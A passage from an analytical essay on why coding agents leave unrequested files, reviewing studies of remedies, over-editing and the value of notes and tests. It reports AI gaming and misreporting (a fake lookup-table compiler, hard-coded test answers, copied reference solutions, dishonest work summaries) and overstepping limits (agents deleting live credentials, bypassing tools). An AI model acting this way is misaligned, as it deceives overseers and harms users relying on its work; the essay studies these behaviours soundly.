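Do and colleagues also tried to prevent the misbehaviour. Their simplest remedy was to add twelve written rules to the prompt, two of which directly concern extra files. The first requires the agent to create files only when the task needs them, and the second requires it to remove temporary files used for testing, execution or debugging before declaring the task complete. The second rule closely resembles the clean-up instruction that Anthropic offers developers.

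They also built five tools for specific jobs, such as replacing the body of one function or finding every file that uses it. Their full remedy, CODE-KIT, adds a second language model that reads each request and gives the agent only the rules and tools that seem relevant. The table shows the share of runs with an unrequested file, averaged over the three task families.

| Remedy | Gemini, smolagents | Gemini, OpenHands | Qwen-Coder, smolagents | Qwen-Coder, OpenHands |
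|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.67% | 6.44% | 2.17% | 31.61% |
| All the written rules | 7.56% | 7.17% | not reported | not reported |
| All the tools | 2.33% | 8.06% | not reported | not reported |
| CODE-KIT | 0.33% | 2.17% | 2.22% | 19.72% |

The rules didn't reduce leftovers overall, even though they mentioned them. In smolagents, the rate fell from 5.5% to 1% on file management tasks but rose from 14.5% to 21.5% on run-or-test tasks. That increase is 14 more runs in 200, which could be chance. An agent may also have treated a test script as necessary for a testing task, which the first rule would allow, but the second rule still required it to delete the script afterward. With the rules, the failure rate in smolagents also rose from 32% to 44%.

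CODE-KIT worked much better with Gemini, possibly because it took away ways to create files. The model that selects the tools has instructions to leave out editing tools when a task only involves analysing or testing code. In smolagents, agents can't write files with ordinary Python commands, so they have few ways to create one without an editing tool. In OpenHands, agents still have the built-in editor and the shell, and the paper reports that they sometimes use these to bypass the new tools. On run-or-test tasks, the rate fell from 14.5% to 1% in smolagents and to 4.5% in OpenHands.

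The results for Qwen-Coder are weaker. In smolagents its low rate didn't change, and in OpenHands it still left files in 52% of run-or-test tasks, down from 78%. Excessive resource use rose in OpenHands from 0.22% of runs to 19%, although the agent failed fewer tasks. The researchers didn't test selected rules and selected tools separately, so how much the selection matters by itself is unclear.

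### What agents leave in bug fixes

People rarely ask a coding agent to run one function. Bug fixes are closer to the invoicing case, and the largest study of them is *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026). It covers 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI with 18 recent models, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects.

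The researchers split each finished patch into blocks of changed lines, counting a new file as one block, and undid the blocks one at a time. If the benchmark's tests still passed without a block, they classed it as unneeded. The benchmark replaces test files before grading, so the researchers couldn't tell this way whether an agent's own tests were needed. They counted those tests, along with the unneeded blocks, as "extra edits".

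On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments and formatting. Combined with the paper's counts, that works out to roughly one extra documentation change for every three patches. This includes changelog entries and edits to existing manuals, which many of these projects may expect, so the number of new files like SUMMARY.md must be lower. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, documentation made up a similar share of the extra edits (12%), but code made up 58%.

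Goel and colleagues also traced each block to the step where the agent wrote it. Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from exploring or debugging, and Goel and colleagues conclude that scratch scripts and debug prints "almost never survive" into successful patches. This seems to contradict the 79% for Claude Code, but part of the difference may come from how they sorted the files. They counted any file with a name like test_fix.py as a test, whatever it contained. Another 4,676 blocks from debugging steps were in test files. They call these regression tests, but a script that only prints a few dates could have the same kind of name, and no human checked the step labels. The conclusion is therefore more reliable for debug prints, and for scripts without test-like names, than for the kind of script the invoicing agent left.

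Models differed widely in how much they added. On average, 84.8% of the blocks in a Sonnet 5.5 patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with only 27.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote more tests of its own. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice to developers on discouraging later GPT-6 models from writing extra tests. Sonnet 5.5's result is harder to reconcile with its unnecessary edits to code that was already correct, though every task here had a real bug to fix.

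Agents sometimes add unneeded reporting to the program itself. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) sorted 530 repairs that worked but changed far more than necessary, and 23.6% of them added features such as plots or more polished reports. A count of new files would miss these additions, although the user still has to review them. The researchers chose these repairs because they changed too much, so the figure doesn't show how common such additions are in repairs generally.

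Patches on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard change test files far less often than those from the Copilot runs. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) manually checked the successful patches of 28 systems on the leaderboard for changes to tests or scripts that reproduce the bug. The median system had seven such patches among the nearly 300 issues it solved. In the Copilot runs, 81.5% of patches changed a test file. The benchmark discards changes to test files, so teams may tell their agents to leave tests alone or remove such files before submitting.

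A few systems were at the other extreme. The entry for the Chinese model GLM 4.6 had extra tests or scripts in 320 of its 341 successful patches. The researchers also kept several entries that used the same harness, SWE-agent, with different models:

| Model in SWE-agent | Successful patches | With extra tests or scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 168 | 136 (81%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 312 | 10 (3%) |
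| Claude 4 Sonnet | 333 | 43 (13%) |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 33 (28%) |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 201 | 201 (100%) |

So the model can matter as much as the harness did in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, though the entries may also differ in settings. The three Claude models show no steady trend across versions.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that explicitly telling systems to keep changes minimal makes their patches smaller. Systems with that instruction wrote patches that were on average 209% larger than the developers' own, compared with 191% for systems without it. This is only a correlation, and a team might add the instruction because its patches were already too large. A small model trained to shorten finished patches worked better, reducing the average excess across four systems from 242% to 4% without reducing the number of issues solved. These figures count lines rather than files, but extra tests and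 scripts made up much of the excess in the most bloated entries.

### Scripts written along the way

An agent may write many scratch files during a task even if the project looks clean at the end. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, studied 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified and counted how often an agent wrote a script nearly identical to an earlier one. With Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, this happened in 20.67% of tasks in Claude Code and 51.33% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler harness that works through shell commands. The repeated scripts made up about 1% of the cost of a task in Claude Code and nearly 10% in Mini-SWE-Agent.

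In Claude Code, most of the repeated scripts were inline: the agent typed the code into a command without saving it. The researchers connect this with a built-in instruction to "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." Agents saved many more scripts as files in Mini-SWE-Agent, which has no such rule. But Claude Code also has dedicated editing tools, so its agents rarely need a script to change code, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the tools. If the version of Claude Code in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR had the same instruction, the instruction didn't stop Sonnet 4.5 from leaving files in most run-or-test tasks.

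Hu and colleagues then wrote general guidance based on what they had seen and added it to the system prompt. It reduced the cost of a task by 8% to 42%, depending on the agent and benchmark. This is a better result than the twelve rules achieved in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, but the guidance had a different aim. It was meant to stop agents from repeating searches, scripts and tests, and an agent can write fewer scripts and still leave one behind.

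### Agents that don't stop

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have the restraint to leave a finished project alone. They gave five models 60 Java programs that were already fairly clean. A simulated user then asked ten times in a row for more refactoring (rearranging code that already works) without ever saying what to change. Three GPT models worked in Codex, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 worked in Claude Code.

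The agents changed the code in 2,546 of the 3,000 turns. Standard measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn, and after that the agents mainly added structure. On the 50 small programs, Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 classes and methods and deleted about 7. Its first turn without edits came at turn 3.24 on average, the earliest of any model, while the GPT models usually kept editing until around the tenth turn.

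An agent could resume editing after a turn with no edits. After its first such turn, Opus 4.8 changed 6.69 times as many lines as the original small programs contained, the most of any model. This was partly because it stopped early and so had more turns left in which to resume.

The paper also reports that agents often edited code in the same turn in which they said no more changes were needed. Opus 4.8 did this in 24.3% of the turns containing such a statement on the small programs and 71.7% on ten larger pieces of student coursework. These figures are shaky because the researchers found the statements with a keyword search, which they tested by checking whether the flagged turns had no edits. By that test the search was right 72% of the time, so about 167 of the roughly 600 flagged turns contained edits. Those turns count both as mistakes by the search and as contradictions by the agent.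 Some keywords also match requests for a more specific goal, which an agent could reasonably make after an edit. The paper mentions manual review only for the turns without edits, so the true number of contradictions is unknown.

The simulated user is also a deliberate worst case, which Jiang and colleagues chose to represent people who direct an agent without reading its changes closely. Someone who asks for refactoring ten times has, in a sense, requested all ten rounds, whereas the invoicing developer asked once for a bug fix. The pattern persisted when the simulated user gave specific directions, as an experienced developer would, and the agents then changed even more code before stopping. In repeated runs of GPT-5.5 on one binary search program, higher reasoning effort led the agent to add more code that it later removed.

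## Whether the extra files help

Anthropic thought that scratch files could improve an agent's work, and some forum users value the notes. But a file is worth leaving behind only if it can help after the task is done. A script may reveal a mistake by the agent and be useless a minute later. An upgrade guide does nothing for the current task and helps only if someone reads it afterwards.

### Documentation written for agents

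The best evidence about documentation is about instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each in its maker's harness, on two sets of coding tasks. The first set came from the popular Python projects in SWE-bench, and a language model wrote the instruction files. The second had 138 issues from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. The table shows the share of issues solved, averaged over the four models.

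| Tasks | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| Less popular projects | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to success. On the smaller set, each model's result has a standard error of about four points, so the study could easily have missed a real two-point gain.

The effect on cost is much clearer. Machine-written files raised costs by over 20% on average, and developers' own files raised them by up to 19%. The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, so they ran more tests, searched more and wrote more files. When the researchers removed the testing advice from the machine-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on one set and 21% on the other, with no significant change in success.

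Summaries of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* differ because the paper has changed. An earlier abstract reported that the files "tend to reduce task success rates", and a conference workshop abstract reported no improvement. Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, gives older figures: a loss of 2–3% from machine-written files and a gain of about 4% from files developers wrote themselves. The current version of the paper concludes only that the files don't generally improve success.

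A smaller experiment had a similar result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 real tasks and found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, though the test could only rule out effects larger than 10 to 15 points. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they designed or connected the code badly, which knowing more about the project wouldn't have fixed.

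The cost result is more disputed. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents with an AGENTS.md file wrote about 20% fewer output tokens and finished about 20% sooner on average. The contents of the files may explain the disagreement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that a short project-specific command can spare an agent failed exploration, while a general instruction to test thoroughly creates work.

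Somebody wanted all of these files, and the harness gave them to the agent automatically. An agent uses tokens on an old SUMMARY.md only if it opens the file, so the 20% increase doesn't apply to unrequested files. The likely reason for the lack of benefit still applies. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that machine-written files mostly repeat existing documentation, so they deleted all the other documentation and reran the test without Claude Code. Machine-written files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own files.

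This doesn't necessarily justify letting agents document a bare project. The model wrote those files before the researchers deleted the documentation, so the files could preserve information that was no longer anywhere else. In a project that never had documentation, an agent can only write down what it finds in the code or learns from the user. SUMMARY.md adds even less. It would be more useful if it recorded something the code doesn't show, such as why the developer chose 28 February over 1 March.

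### Tests and scratch scripts

A test script seems more likely to help, because the agent can run it before finishing. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how six models handled the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with Mini-SWE-Agent. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved slightly more, 74.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% but solved 63.4%.

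Stronger models may need fewer tests, so this comparison can't show what the tests contribute. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the instructions for four of the models and ran them on the same issues again.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved, before and after | Input tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
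| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 issues it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. The two models told not to write tests both did slightly worse, and Chen and colleagues avoid calling the results equivalent. For Kimi, the plausible range runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better. If the tests do help Kimi, it uses about twice as many input tokens to get that help.

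DeepSeek's results look worse on the 373 issues where it actually stopped writing test files, with 49 solutions lost and 28 gained. But it gained 11 and lost 3 on the 54 issues where it wrote no test file either time, and a change in test writing can't explain that. Its first attempts had succeeded more often with test files (63%) than without (40%), so some of both changes may be luck evening out on the second attempt.

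The experiment has other limitations. Each model attempted each issue once per instruction, and some of the new runs used a different version of the harness. The agents could also still run existing tests or type a quick check into the shell, so the experiment is only about new test files and doesn't show that agents can skip checking their work.

Whether the files are worth keeping depends more on their contents. In all five models that wrote enough test files to analyse, commands that print a value outnumbered assertions, which fail automatically if a value is wrong. On the issues it solved with test files, Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print commands and five assertions per issue. Many of these files must therefore be like test_fix.py, which helps the agent at the time but won't warn anyone if the bug returns.

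Even a test script may be wrong. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that uses generated tests to guide repairs, counts a script as correct only if it reproduces the original bug and passes once the official fix is applied. By that standard, about 13% of scripts were correct when a model wrote them without guidance, and between 23% and 46% when the system guided it. The researchers still found that imperfect tests improved repairs. This is plausible because an agent can notice that a test is wrong and ignore it, but a colleague who finds the tests months later doesn't know which ones the agent ignored.

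### Notes as memory

Notes are most clearly useful when an agent would otherwise forget, and some training environments make them essential. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), the harness clears the context window when it is nearly full, and the agent continues with only the path to a file it has just written. The result depends on that file, so it passes the third of the four questions used here.

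In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Deleting the agent's own files before every call to the model lowered its average score from 24.0% to 19.9%. The researchers then had the harness record every move and its result in a log that the agent could search. With this log, the agent scored 41.2% when it kept its own files and 40.7% when they were deleted.

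The agent's files helped when they were its only lasting record, but a complete log helped far more and made the files nearly redundant. The agent without a log spent 30% of its tool calls writing files, compared with 5% for the agent with one. The four-point loss is only a rough guide to how much notes help a coding agent, because the deleted files included helper code as well as notes, and puzzle games aren't software projects.

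Coding agents can also benefit from a record the harness keeps, without having to write anything down themselves. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026), GPT-5 mini running in Mini-SWE-Agent solved 281 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, and 320 when the harness also showed it an up-to-date account of the run's state.

Anthropic reports that in its internal test of search agents, automatically trimming the context improved performance by 29%, and adding a memory tool, which lets agents keep their own notes, raised the improvement to 39%. The tool stores these notes in a separate directory, so the result doesn't support leaving notes in the user's project.

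A note also helps only if an agent reads it. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), researchers gave an agent a memory store prefilled with relevant facts, plus guidance on using it, but the agent never consulted it in 114 turns. That is a single case, and the agents in Gao and Chen's sessions did consult their notes. Some models hardly write notes at all. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model wrote them in only 6 of the first 48 runs in which it could.

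The main experiment in that paper tested reminders supplied by the harness, so it doesn't measure the value of the agent's own notes. But its results show how small studies can mislead. After 48 coding tasks, the agent with reminders had solved 29 and the agent without them 25, but after 98 tasks the totals were 47 and 48. Rerunning a task changed the outcome about one time in five.

The question most relevant to SUMMARY.md is whether a summary of one task helps with the next. *REM* (2026) compares several kinds of record from earlier runs on 99 coding tasks. Agents without any record solved 23 to 26 tasks in three rounds. Agents given summaries of earlier runs solved 23 or 24, and those in a condition labelled "wrong summary" solved 23. Agents using the paper's own system, which withholds the detailed record until one of the agent's checks fails, solved 26 to 29. This slight improvement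 suggests that an agent may get more from a record when it is stuck than from a summary it reads at the start.

Summaries help more when the task is to recall earlier work. In *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), adding notes to a search of raw records from earlier runs raised the accuracy of answers about those runs from 42.8% to 51.0% on the smaller set of records and from 38.1% to 45.9% on the larger one. This supports the practice of the forum user who had an agent read old notes to regain context after weeks away, though the benefit doesn't extend to a user who is finished with the task.

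Teams that want such notes can keep them apart from the code. The *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) has a second agent write Markdown notes after the work, including notes on failed approaches, and stores them in a separate directory for each session.

### Patches that lack the files a project wants

Agents also leave out tests and documentation that projects do need. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and judged none ready to merge.

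Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, even though METR had spent most of its time on the agent's instructions improving the parts about testing and submitting the work. Three had missing or substandard documentation, and two had other problems with code quality. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each one, roughly a third of the time the original work took. The sample is very small, the estimate is rough, and both projects have unusually high standards.

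This is consistent with the complaints about too many files, because an agent can leave out the tests and documentation that maintainers want in particular places while adding a summary nobody wants. An agent that learned to write fewer files of every kind would produce less clutter but more patches like these four.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches. It estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, even after allowing for how often they rejected human patches. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Agents had also left debugging files behind, but METR removed these by hand to avoid penalising agents for files they hadn't been told to delete, so the study can't show whether a maintainer would have rejected a patch because of them.

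### Who benefits, and when

The evidence is much better for help during the task than for help afterwards.

| File | While the agent works | Once the task is over |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch script | May help it find mistakes, at a high cost in tokens for some models | Little use to anyone |
| Test with real checks | Similar | Could catch a returning bug, if the test is correct |
| Working notes | Help when the agent would otherwise lose its history | Help if the work resumes and someone reads them |
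| Project documentation | No direct help | Helps when it adds something the project lacks |
| Summary of the change | No direct help | May help the user understand the change |

The last entry is the least certain, because all the experiments on summaries and notes measured how well agents performed, not whether users understood the change. The rater experiment outlined earlier would help if researchers also timed the developers' reviews and counted the wrong patches they caught. A clear summary might speed up the review of a large change, though probably not of a two-line fix.

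## How the behaviour differs from reward hacking

An unrequested SUMMARY.md file can look like reward hacking because both may come from a reward that doesn't match what the user wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) separates two such problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, and illustrates both with an office-cleaning robot. The robot causes a side effect when it knocks over a vase to clean faster, because its reward depends on the cleaning and not on the vase. It hacks its reward when it earns points for seeing no mess and covers the mess with something it can't see through.

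In the invoicing case, test_fix.py is a lot like the knocked-over vase. The agent made it while working on the fix, and tests give no reward for deleting it. SUMMARY.md fits the comparison less well. Knocking over the vase saves the robot time, but writing a summary uses extra tokens, so a reward that merely ignores the file can't explain why the agent writes it. Training may have rewarded looking thorough, in which case writing the file would be much closer to reward hacking.

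### Reward hacking in coding agents

Reward hacking by coding agents mostly involves tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built tasks on which an agent could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or editing the test files. Both Codex and Claude Code cheated explicitly on some of these tasks.

An extreme example comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They asked agents to build whole programs and gave them visible tests to work against, each covering one feature. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features without adding requirements. Their measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

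$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software around the agent chose the lookup version, which had the higher visible score.

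Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include such gaps in their measure, although they don't consider them deliberate.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts a passing run as a violation only with evidence of a mechanism (such as a way around the evaluation), of intent, and of an actual or intended effect on the grade or the submitted answer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the compared models had all passed, it found violations on 24% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The task sets and settings varied, so these comparisons are rough. Still, the newest results don't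 fit the pattern in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which used tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating and found that stronger models generally cheated more.

### The two behaviours compared

The table compares the fake compiler with an accurate SUMMARY.md.

| Question | Fake compiler | SUMMARY.md |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do the requested task? | No | Yes |
| Does the act raise a score in the current setting? | Yes | Not a test score, but possibly an AI judge's |
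| Does it depend on a flaw in the grader? | Yes, because hidden tests expose it | Not with tests, since better ones change nothing |
| Is it concealed? | Yes, from anyone who sees only the visible test results | No |
| Who bears the cost? | Anyone who relies on the compiler | The user who pays for the file and reads or deletes it |

The first question doesn't always settle whether an agent is reward hacking. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs, agents often cheated by finding the reference solution in the project's git history. A copied solution can fix the bug, and a real user might be glad to have it, but it counts as a violation because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can work out the solution itself. Reward hacking doesn't require concealment either, since an agent can write an expected answer into its code and admit it in a comment.

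The third question, whether a better grader would take away the advantage, best separates unrequested files from reward hacking. If it would, the agent was exploiting the grader. Under hidden tests, the fake compiler scores zero, but the invoicing fix scores the same with or without SUMMARY.md.

Reward hacking may also decline without unrequested files becoming less common. Fable 5.1 had far fewer violations than Fable 5, yet Anthropic's prompting guide for Fable 5.1 covers leftover files in the most detail. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody seems to have measured both behaviours in the same runs.

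### Verbosity, sycophancy and destructive overreach

An unrequested summary is most like verbosity. The reader loses some time, but the agent has answered the question and the extra text is in plain view. Verbosity can raise a score, since some reward models and AI judges favour length, but people also get long answers when nobody is grading. Anthropic warns that Opus 5's replies can run long by default and that lowering the effort setting doesn't reliably shorten them.

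Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, is closer to reward hacking than creating unrequested files is. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound and gets only praise hasn't received the assessment they asked for. They may still rate the response highly because they can't tell, or don't want to know, that the praise is undeserved. The praise works only if they take it for an honest opinion, and they are usually the one who suffers when the plan fails.

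Destructive overreach differs from reward hacking in nearly the same ways as an unrequested SUMMARY.md, but it can do far more harm. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which three of four agents, asked to tidy a folder, deleted the only copy of a live system's credentials. The agents removed the rubbish as requested, and deleting the credentials earned them nothing. The paper treats such overreach as separate from reward hacking. Anthropic's system card, in a copy titled *claude fable 5*, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions to serve a user's goals while showing internal signs of awareness that the actions are transgressive. That awareness makes the behaviour more worrying, but the behaviour still doesn't involve a grader.

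### If training rewarded the look of thoroughness

The best argument against the distinction is an example in the 2016 paper. A designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. Amodei and colleagues expect the robot to use more than it needs, or to pour bleach down the drain to look successful, and they class this as reward hacking. A robot that uses too much bleach may still clean the office, so reward hacking can occur even when the task gets done.

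The invoicing agent could be a similar case, with documentation in place of bleach. If graders gave credit for looking thorough, SUMMARY.md would result from a flawed reward, just as the fake compiler resulted from inadequate tests. Amodei and colleagues also treat side effects and reward hacking as two results of the same general mistake, a wrong objective function.

The origin of a habit doesn't settle what the agent is doing now. Someone who got marks at school for showing every step may still write out every step when splitting a restaurant bill, even though nobody there is awarding marks. Models may have similar habits. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general drive to please graders.

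An agent that skips difficult tests out of habit is still reward hacking, even if it has no notion of a grader, because it corrupts test results that the developer relies on. So whether an act is reward hacking also depends on whether it exploits a measure that someone is using now, whatever the agent has in mind. Adding SUMMARY.md doesn't exploit one, because the invoicing developer relies on the due dates and the tests, not on the summary.

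Much of the objection still holds despite this reply. If training did reward the look of thoroughness, writing the file was reward hacking at that stage, because the grader was flawed and the file raised the score. It could become reward hacking again if a company uses an AI judge to choose between two agents' patches and the judge favours the one with a summary. A user who trusts a fix more because it comes with a tidy report is also a kind of grader. Whether the file is a harmless habit or an exploit therefore depends on the setting.

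However, the objection depends on an unconfirmed explanation. If the agent picked up the habit by imitating well-documented projects, a flawed reward didn't create it, though a reward that ignores leftover files may have let it persist.

Some useless additions are reward hacks. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a training version of o3 added unrelated text-parsing code because a hidden grading script in its workspace checked for it. Those lines might look to a reviewer like any other unrequested extra.

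### A report of work that never happened

Suppose an agent writes in SUMMARY.md that it ran every test, but it ran none. Users have complained about similar reports. The agent's fix may still be correct, so checking only whether it did the task could miss the false claim.

The three conditions from the Scale AI team of Luo, Luu and colleagues are more useful here. The team counts deliberate misrepresentation as a mechanism and doesn't require separate proof of intent for acts that are deceptive in themselves. The remaining condition is a link to the grade. A false claim is reward hacking if an AI judge reads it or the agent wrote it to influence one. When tests alone decide the grade and the agent wasn't trying to influence it, the claim is dishonest but not a reward hack. The developer has a serious problem either way, and it would be just as serious if the claim were in the chat rather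 than in a file.

False reports and reward hacking also seem to vary separately between models. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's system card for a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 had violations on 73% of the compared SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The summary figures are second-hand and come from a different kind of test, but the comparison suggests that a model can describe failed work honestly and still cheat to pass.

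### A helper script that gets the tests to pass

Anthropic discusses helper scripts in its advice on passing tests, separately from its advice on leftover files. It warns that Claude may focus too heavily on tests or use helper scripts as workarounds in complex refactoring. Its suggested prompt forbids both helper scripts and hard-coded answers, though the two can be very different.

Suppose the invoicing agent writes a script that prints due dates, uses the output to find its mistake, and fixes the calculation. If the agent leaves the script behind, it is only an unrequested artifact. The agent is reward hacking if the script instead saves the due dates that the tests expect in a file, and the program looks up its answers there. The tests then pass, but the next customer's invoice is still wrong.

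*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Reading the test files doesn't count as reward hacking, but hard-coding the expected answers for known cases does, even if the agent copied them from an example in the request and never opened a test file.

A check for unneeded files could easily miss the second version. If the developer deletes the file of stored dates, the tests fail, so the file appears necessary. Trying some new invoices would expose the problem.

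A new file in the tests folder can also look more suspicious than it is. An appendix on reward hacking in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) quotes an agent that was told it didn't have to modify the tests, so it decided to create a separate test file. That file can't improve the score unless the grader runs it or gives credit for it.

### Changing who sees the files

Experiments could help distinguish these explanations by changing who sees the files. The training experiment described earlier, which hides leftover files from the grader, would test where the habit came from. Testing what a trained agent is doing takes much less work, since a researcher can tell the agent who will see the files and count how many it leaves.

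To test whether an agent writes summaries to impress a grader or to inform the user, it works better to tell it separately whether the grader and the user will read them than to simply say that nobody will. An agent with either motive should stop if told that nobody will read the summaries, so the result wouldn't distinguish the two.

| Reason for writing the file | "The grader won't see new files" | "The user won't see new files" | "New files will be deleted before anyone looks" |
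|---|---|---|---|
| To impress a grader | Fewer | No change | Fewer |
| To inform the user | No change | Fewer | Fewer |
| As notes for a later session | No change | No change | Fewer |
| As notes for this task | No change | No change | No change |
| Out of habit | No change | No change | No change |

The last two rows have the same predictions, but the log can help tell them apart, because an agent that uses its notes has to reopen them. The researcher should also record the length of the final chat message, since an agent that wants to look thorough may move its report there. The control group needs a neutral sentence about files, such as one giving the folder's location, in case any mention of files changes the count. If agents normally leave a summary in 30% of runs, detecting a fall to 20% would take about 300 runs for each statement.

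Stating a grader's preferences in the prompt has several weaknesses. In early experiments with invented documents, Højmark and colleagues found that a model which had learned one party's preference could assume that others shared it, so they paired each grader preference with an opposite preference from someone else. A model that reads about the grader in its prompt might make the same assumption. When the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt, models occasionally recognised the statement as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Responses also depended on where the statement appeared. GPT-5.5 responded clearly when it was in the developer's instructions but only weakly when it was in the user's message, while the versions of o3 responded most when it was in the user's message.

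They concluded that such prompts can detect an effect but can't reliably rank models by its size. The statements about files would probably have the same limitation, so they would be useful for tracking a fall in one model's count but not for comparing models.

### What better tests leave behind

Developers who discover reward hacking usually try to close the loophole, which can be difficult. Luo, Luu and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used to reach protected information could leave another route open, so they had to rerun agents on the repaired tasks to check that the loophole was closed. In SpecBench, adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

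None of these repairs would remove SUMMARY.md, because the tests never scored it. To remove it, a developer needs an instruction, a clean-up step or a training penalty that covers leftover files. Those measures wouldn't have stopped Codex from submitting the fake compiler, because a compiler was the file it was supposed to produce.

More careful grading could help with both problems. Amodei and colleagues point out that replacing a thorough review with less thorough checks makes side effects and reward hacking worse. A reviewer with time to inspect the whole project would notice the lookup table and could also mark the agent down for an unwanted summary.

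A penalty for leftover files creates a new score that agents can exploit. An agent could avoid the penalty by putting the summary in the README or in code comments, and the unwanted text would then be a real reward hack. The penalty also shouldn't cover every extra file because, as Amodei and colleagues note, there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

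## How to measure restraint

An agent shows restraint when it produces the files people want and no others. Counting leftover files measures only whether it avoids unwanted ones. No published benchmark found so far measures both for files, but several recent ones measure other kinds of overstepping, and their designers ran into problems that a test for files would share.

### OverEager-Gen

The case of the deleted credentials comes from OverEager-Gen, a benchmark that Qu and colleagues published in May 2026. It has 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request and a small folder of files. The researchers ran Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI with six models, in 15 combinations and about 7,500 runs. They call an action $op$ overeager if

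$$op \notin A \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \varnothing \ \text{ or }\ \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \varnothing\right)$$

Here $A$ is everything the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The first condition in the brackets means that the action changed something, such as a file. The second means that it read from a place listed as sensitive, such as the folder that holds login keys.

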